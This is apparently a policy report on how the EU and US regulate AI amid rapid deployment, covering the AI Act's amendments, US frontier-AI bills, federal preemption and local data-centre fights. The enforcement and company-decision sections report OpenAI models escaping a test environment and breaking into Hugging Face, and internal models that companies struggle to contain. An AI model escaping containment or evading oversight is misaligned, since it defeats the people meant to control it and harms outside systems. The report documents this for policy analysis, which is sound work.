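Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

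A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is less capable than expected for a model above the threshold. The Commission may also designate smaller models that it considers just as risky. Developers of designated models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

Negotiators chose computing power because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. In December 2023 the threshold probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps one Google model. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above it. But the threshold measures the size of a training run, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, training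 a model as capable as one at the threshold in December 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^23 operations three years later, about as many as GPT-3 took. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which is the kind of adjustable control Collingridge recommended.

The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. About a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society helped draft it, led by independent chairs including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It was due by May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on documentation, copyright and safety, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and test for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.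 It must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before it releases the model.

Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies can sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing does not prove that a company obeys the law, and signatories set their own limits and report their own results.

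### Postponing the high-risk rules

The duties for high-risk uses are broad. For example, a system must be accurate enough and people must be able to oversee it. Companies were counting on technical standards for the practical details, but Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by February 2026 but were still a draft in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. National governments were late too. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

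In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws intended partly to cut firms' costs. It would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until standards were ready, or until a final date at the latest. According to a Council press release, the package stems from reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's weak economy, after which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay but preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

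The two sides then disagreed over factory machines and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted such products to follow only the safety laws of their own industries. The centre-left and several governments objected, and talks broke down that spring, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* recounts. The Social Democrats in Germany's own governing coalition also urged lawmakers to resist. A deal on 7 May took machinery out of most of the Act, on condition that the Commission write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Other products, such as medical devices, got a narrower exception for cases where existing law already protects people equally well.

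Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. They did not postpone the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models (the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

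| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hidden marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
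| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If AI continues to spread among EU firms at a rate of 0.5 a year, the share using it will have risen from about 35% on the original date for stand-alone systems to about half on the new one. Only some of these firms use AI for anything high-risk. But the delay also affects products for much longer than sixteen months. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can go on selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company can therefore avoid the rules for recruitment software if it puts the software on the market by November 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards.

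Amnesty International called the package an unprecedented rollback, objected to this exemption in particular, and pointed to the lobbying budgets of large technology companies. Civil society groups had trouble taking part. The Act promised them an advisory forum, but seven months after applications closed the Commission had not set it up. Meanwhile, according to 35 organisations and researchers, debate on the package took place in meetings with a small group drawn mainly from industry. The forum was running by November 2026, after the law had changed. Olson would have expected industrial firms to do better, because they knew what the duties would cost them, while a job applicant whom software might reject in 2027 had no reason to follow the talks.

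The same law shows that the EU can also move fast. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of women and children. Parliament and the Council added a ban on such systems to the package, and the ban took effect in December, less than a year after the scandal. The harm was obvious, hardly anyone would defend it in public, and a suitable bill was already before Parliament.

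### What a panel of experts expected in 2024

Just before the Act entered into force, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked European specialists how well it would last (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements. Of the 203 people they invited from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 took part in at least one round.

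Eighteen of the 22 panel members thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. None thought it unlikely. Only two expected governments to severely restrict larger models on safety grounds within a few years. About a third expected the Act's risk-based approach to cope with more capable general-purpose systems, a quarter did not, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

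Respondents disagreed about whether law has to lag behind technology. One thought that people adopt AI faster than anyone can understand its effects, while democracies are slow because they have to consult every group. This respondent wanted quicker methods, such as supervised trials. Another called the lag an old argument that is "not universally true", because a law can set out values that every new technology must respect.

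The case of ChatGPT gives some support to each. In March 2023, four months after its release, Italy's privacy regulator used the EU's 2016 data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The regulator was thus able to act under an existing law while the AI Act was still being negotiated. Yet panellists also complained that regulators had done little about ChatGPT's poor fit with data protection law, so a suitable law did not guarantee firm enforcement.

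This is close to the panel's main conclusion. When asked what would keep the Act useful as AI changes, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, and 61% said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on any one technology. Four in five opposed continued reliance on self-regulation. The panel also wanted more citizen participation, but ranked it last when they had to choose between priorities.

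Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the pacing problem is a real barrier to democratic oversight, but their data show only that specialists expect it to be one. Only two panelists in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the panel probably had more faith in regulation than a balanced one would. The second round also asked new questions and admitted new people, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the others.

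### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. It is unclear whether the Act covered the break-in. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that the Act generally exempts tests carried out before a model's release. But Jimmy Farrell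 of the think tank Pour Demain thinks the Act's safety duties begin before training if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe.

The Act ties most duties to putting a model on the market, but these models did damage when no customer had access to them. A law whose duties begin at release may come too late to prevent such harm, even if legislators pass it years in advance.

The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act requires the Commission to give the office enough staff and money but does not allocate any. In the spring, Britain's AI Security Institute had published, within six days, tests of Mythos, the Anthropic model that completed the simulated network attack. The institute had more people with the relevant expertise than the EU did,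 but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill because, unlike the EU, it had no legal power to demand access.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Three campaign groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with tests and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their own models. Refusing to answer the Commission can lead to a fine under the Act, whereas OpenAI could have declined under a voluntary code.

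### Too early and too late

The case that the Act came too early rests mainly on the high-risk rules. Legislators set dates for these rules before the standards existed, then had to change the law before the rules applied to anyone. The draft's focus on single uses was out of date within two years. One Delphi panel expert noted that many saw the Act as rushed and too early even though it had taken years to write. Critics also blame the Act for Europe's weakness in AI, but Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund doubt this, since much of the Act had not taken effect. Companies may still have held back because they expected the rules, though this would be hard to measure.

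People who think the Act came too late point to AI models. The Commission gained its powers under the Act three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. By then, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and leading models could attack computer networks. After the summer's break-ins, Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of Parliament, said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes. A member of the Delphi panel also raised Collingridge's problem, warning that the market might settle into an unsafe pattern.

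Starting in 2021 probably still saved time. If the Commission had proposed the Act on the day ChatGPT was released, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the Act would have entered into force in March 2026 and model developers could not have been fined under it until March 2028. Legislators might have worked faster after ChatGPT, since they wrote most of the rules for general-purpose AI in a year. But they would also have been negotiating in 2025, when EU leaders wanted fewer rules for business, and might have passed a weaker law or none at all.

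| Rule | Speed of spread | Supporters first organised | Takes effect | Use by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users within a year | By August 2021 | Duties 2025, enforceable 2026 | About 700 million weekly users; over a billion | Binding rules, few staff to enforce them |
| High-risk uses | 8% of EU firms in 2023, 20% in 2025 | By early 2021 | Due December 2027 | Perhaps half of EU firms using any AI | Postponed, with older products exempt |
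| Sexual deepfakes | Unknown | Early 2026 at the latest | December 2026 | Unknown | Banned |

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different speeds. Employers and hospitals adopt AI slowly enough that the EU could have written the standards first and set the dates afterwards. Model developers moved too fast for that, and starting early gave the Commission powers over them that it would otherwise still be asking for. But the early start could not secure a lasting majority for the high-risk rules or a budget for the AI Office. Supporters had to win those again after the law had passed, when the affected companies knew much better what it would cost them.

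## Safety rules for frontier AI in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but most of the leading federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 would have overridden such laws. In November 2026, after a summer of AI break-ins and an election, members of Congress first proposed strong bills that would let the states go further.

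### A danger shared by everyone

Taxi drivers knew that Uber was costing them money, but almost nobody can show that a developer's careless testing of a model has left them worse off, because the danger falls on everyone and the worst of it has not happened. Olson would expect such a scattered public to lose to a handful of developers, even if a safety rule were worth far more to the public than it cost the developers.

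Nonprofits funded by donations do some of the campaigning on the public's behalf. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others wrote to the Senate (ARI 2026). They wanted the government to set safety standards and independent examiners to check models before anyone uses them, even inside the company.

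Developers also hold most of the information. According to the letter, neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". A taxi owner could count Uber's cars outside a station, but a legislator mostly has to rely on the developer to learn whether an unreleased model can attack a power grid.

Some harms from frontier AI would be permanent. New York could still reduce taxi medallion owners' debts ten years after Uber arrived, but once thieves have copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no law can recall the copies.

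Adoption figures give no warning either, because developers use new models in their own laboratories before selling them. For example, no customers were using the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

### California's veto and its second law

The first binding federal rule came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

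California's legislature tried to do more with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Its computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

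OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's own members of Congress. OpenAI argued that such risks were a matter for the federal government. More than a hundred employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. The legislature passed it in August, although nobody could point to a disaster it would have prevented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost, and so could miss small models used in dangerous settings while covering large ones that did harmless work.

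Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, which the governor signed a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of how they assess the risks of models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require outside audits, and it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

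New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

California started almost three years after the European Commission but could enforce its law seven months before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California was quicker partly because its law required much less.

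### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to take their place. Democrats and many Republican state officials objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this ban from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

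The case for preemption is democratic as well as commercial. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in California can determine what people in Ohio can use, although they have no vote there. The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring software, and only a few concern frontier models. The group also estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed up adoption.

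Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

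Ride-hailing companies had escaped city rules by turning to state governments. AI companies have tried to escape state rules by turning to the federal government, so far without success, and meanwhile they have to fight the states one at a time. The CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

### From a ceiling to a floor

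A federal law can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which lets them add stronger rules. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have set a ceiling on some rules for three years. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce, would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

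Those standards would have required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. This included risks from internal use, such as the chance that a model gets around human oversight. Breaking the rules could have cost developers $1 million a day. But Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Three years is short for a statute, but ChatGPT had been available for only three and a half years.

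In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill applied only to developers training models above 10^26 operations and that its duties grew with the size of the developer. The bill would still have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reports. A Senate draft in September offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. It would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

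On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its ceiling with a floor. The same day, three other House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which they also described as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

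All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in early December 2026 | Outline of a new version | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
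| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval | Federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator may require them |
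| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

It is hard to tell why the ceiling disappeared. The break-ins that summer, the advertisements that had been running since June, and the election, which put Democrats in a position to write the next bill, might each have been enough.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Congress had been slow even with milder ones. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will also need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

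### A permitting act with no rules for models

In November 2026, protesters gathered outside the Brooklyn home of Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, to demand that he block a bill on a different subject, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to *People Storm the Streets to Protest Monday’s Data Center Vote* (Jones, 2026).

*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill of nearly 500 pages that would speed up federal permits for energy, transport and industrial projects. It would also make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. One sponsor's office expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy. None of the provisions it describes would govern how developers build, test or release models, so the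 act would leave California's SB 53 as strong as it is now.

Opponents nevertheless call the act preemption. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) argues that it takes away "the few levers" that local, state and Tribal authorities have over large technology companies. Environmental groups object that it limits court review. Authorities and courts can use these powers to block buildings and power lines, which frontier developers need. The act could make it harder to delay the construction of computing capacity without setting any rules for the models that run on it.

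The Senate passed the act on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with Schumer in favour. Ten days earlier, 73 senators had voted to advance it, and 65 did so in the last procedural vote, according to No Dirty Data Center Deal's *BAAJA Vote Tracker*, a page run by the act's opponents. The protests may have reduced support for the act, though senators sometimes vote to advance a bill they mean to oppose. The House had not yet voted on the act when the Senate sent it over.

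### Eighteen months to wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it and the president signed it on the first day of the new session, most of its duties would start in July 2028.

Models can change a great deal in less time than that. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures how well it works out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

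That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The like-for-like rise was therefore from under 1% to 79% in eight months. A puzzle score does not measure how dangerous a model is, and developers work hard to improve their results on new tests. But safety standards written in March for systems that could not learn an unfamiliar game would have been out of date by November.

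The delay would give the regulator time to hire evaluators and write standards, which it must do before anyone can comply. The EU had trouble with its rules for high-risk AI because it set compliance dates before the standards existed. Hashim and colleagues support the bill but call the delay its biggest problem.

Almost as soon as the act became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. To use that power well, the secretary would need to know that a model is dangerous, but most of the provisions for getting that information would take effect later. Until then, officials would depend on what developers told them and on state laws such as SB 53.

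The bill also tries to narrow the gap by slowing the technology. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would help most during the first 18 months, but it would probably not be in place yet.

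The executive branch can move much faster. In early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced two months earlier, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But the deadline does not rest on a new act of Congress, so a later president could easily undo it, as happened with Biden's reporting rule.

*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. The comparison supports Schiff's call for a law but only partly supports an argument about speed, because Congress has had about twenty years to deal with social media and, by his account, is still failing.

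### Decisions inside the companies

Meanwhile, developers have made safety decisions of their own. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

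*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company had changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These precautions seem sensible, and no legislature could have ordered them within days. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. SB 53 gives the public limited control over such choices. California does not decide what goes into a large developer's plan, since, as Jacobs put it, "the companies write their own rules", but it can fine the developer for breaking the plan it has published.

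The next decisions may be larger. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling these models in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Because the report relies on what insiders say, we can't tell from it how common each opinion is.

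Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. There would then be no outside users to object to losing access to a model. But people would also lose the signs they usually respond to, such as customers, adoption figures and outside researchers trying the product. Meanwhile, the company could go on using the model to write code and develop its successor.

Developers also help write the laws. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He also warned that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation later. Schiff, by contrast, was glad that the largest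 companies were asking for rules. Both could be right, since a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it finds acceptable.

### The midterms, campaign money and polls

Politicians campaigned on AI in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if fast deployment had already taken safety out of voters' hands. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to do anything before the election beyond a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. Six weeks later, Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in an election where AI was a newly prominent issue.

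The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. It notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres. Concern about these harms, which families can see, may have drawn attention to catastrophic risk as well, but a legislator elected on electricity prices will not necessarily put much effort into rules for testing unreleased models.

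The industry did not get the result it wanted, despite the money it put into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to oppose what it saw as excessive regulation. The contest was partly between AI companies, since Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules.

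A post-election analysis in *Transformer*, the newsletter that Hashim edits, found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also suggested that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A campaign group's record depends on which races it chose, and 2026 was a good year for groups that backed Democrats. The results are therefore better evidence that industry money failed to frighten candidates than that voters chose a safety policy. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed spending in the midterms.

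Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. A *Transformer* poll, which Hashim and colleagues cite in December 2026, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. People who answer such questions do not have to give anything up, and few will have chosen a candidate on this basis. Still, these surveys show no public demand for faster frontier development comparable to the support Uber had from the many voters who liked its service and feared losing it.

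### Four meanings of "foreclose"

ChatGPT's rapid spread was the background to all the American disputes, which differ in the other facts.

| What people wanted | First organised | First binding rule | Use by then | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety rules | By early 2024 | California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users; about 18% of US firms | Won disclosure, not limits on release |
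| Federal safety rules | By early 2023 | Biden's reporting order, October 2023 | About 100 million weekly users | Order revoked; three bills pending |
| A federal override of state rules | By spring 2025 | None that overrides them | – | Failed in the Senate; later drafts not enacted |

When people say that rapid deployment "forecloses" democratic decisions, they may mean that irreversible harm will come before a law can. Nobody can prove this before the harm happens. The risk is serious if the internal models are as hard to control as Axios reports and the main duties of the strongest bill cannot start before mid-2028. But speed alone did not cause the delay. Twenty-one months after ChatGPT appeared, California's legislature passed a bill with audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Americans lack those rules today because the governor vetoed the bill.

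The evidence that the people who profit from AI have become too strong to restrain is weak so far. They are rich, and many workers and savers now share in the boom, but the industry lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, lost in Connecticut and did badly in the midterms. AI users are also less of an obstacle to regulation than Uber's passengers were, because a rule that holds back an unreleased model takes away nothing they already have. The evidence could become stronger if voters' pensions and jobs come to depend on the next model.

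Federal preemption would bar states from making their own AI rules. Congress or the White House has proposed it at least five times since May 2025, in the moratorium, the March framework, the June draft, the first FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft. None of these has become law, and the newest bills have dropped preemption. The executive order remains in force and may discourage some states from legislating, but states can still pass laws and defend them in court.

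The evidence best supports the view that companies are already making the decisions. They choose when to pause, how much risk to accept and whether to use a model they consider too risky to sell. Congress could change this whenever it had the votes, but until it does, a few executives will make these choices, some of which may be impossible to reverse. A weak federal law could also prolong this arrangement by persuading legislators that they had dealt with the subject. After Congress passed Section 230, it took 22 years to narrow it substantially.

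## Data centres and driverless taxis: AI that needs local permission

A company can start using a new AI model without asking any town council, but it needs somewhere to run the model. Data centres take land, electricity and often water, and driverless taxis use public streets, so somebody outside the company has to agree to them. In 2026, opponents stopped data centres worth at least tens of billions of dollars, and unions helped keep driverless taxis out of New York and Massachusetts.

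### The approvals a data centre needs

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to News From The States, and a national laboratory predicted that the share could double or triple by 2028. To do so, it would have to grow by 15% to 25% a year. By comparison, ChatGPT's weekly users increased by half in the eleven months to September 2026.

A large project usually needs several approvals, and they differ in how much a refusal matters.

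| Approval | Who usually decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Stops the project at that site, unless a court overrules it |
| Grid connection | Power company and state regulators | Stops the project, unless the developer generates its own power |
| Water | City or regional water supplier | Forces a new cooling system or a new site |
| Tax relief | State legislature or local government | Makes the project less profitable |

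Zoning and the grid connection are the main points at which a data centre can be blocked. Charges and taxes give less leverage. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, wants data centres to pay a penny for each gallon of water and to lose a sales-tax exemption worth $38 million, Fortune (2026) reported. A centre that used a million gallons a day would pay $3.65 million a year for the water, which would hardly deter an investor spending billions. Texas has more to bargain with, because its exemption has a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

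### Project Blue in Tucson

A dispute in Arizona in 2025 involved most of these approvals. In June residents learned of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre that the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build near Tucson. On 17 June Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to rezone 290 acres and sell them to Beale. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the public didn't know that the intended user was Amazon Web Services until journalists reported it in July.

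The site lay outside the city limits, and Beale wanted Tucson to annex it so that the city would supply water. Opponents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and filled the public meetings. On 6 August, seven weeks after the county's vote, the city council unanimously rejected the plan.

The council's unanimous vote cut off the city's water but did not stop the project. Beale kept working on the site under county rules, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water, and arranged to buy electricity from the local power company. In December the state's utility regulators approved the power contract. The opponents had organised quickly, but the city's water was the only thing Beale needed that the council controlled, and Beale found a substitute.

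### Moratoria and ballot measures

Many local governments have since acted before anyone proposed a project. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium, or temporary ban, on data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to a specific project. By the summer of 2026, places with no proposed project were also passing moratoriums. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because local water is short.

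State governments then moved to pause data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre planned for the site of a closed mill (Stateside, *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*). New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for data centres above 20 megawatts (North Dakota Legislature memo). Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of 14 July set the threshold at 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The order was the first statewide moratorium in the country. Three weeks later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid connections for data centres until the state completed an audit (McGuireWoods, 2026).

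In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and rejected or restricted data centres in 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control. The measures were mostly in places where people already cared enough to put the question on the ballot, so the results overstate how much of the country would vote the same way.

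Opposition to data centres grew much faster than the number of buildings. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of groups fighting them rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. These groups also had an advantage that taxi companies lacked in their fight against Uber. Uber's passengers lived in the city that wanted to restrict it, whereas a data centre's customers can live anywhere and will not notice if the company builds in another county. Developers therefore have few local users to mobilise, though building workers who want the jobs partly make up for this.

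### Counting the cancelled projects

Several organisations count how many projects the opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely.

| Counter | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
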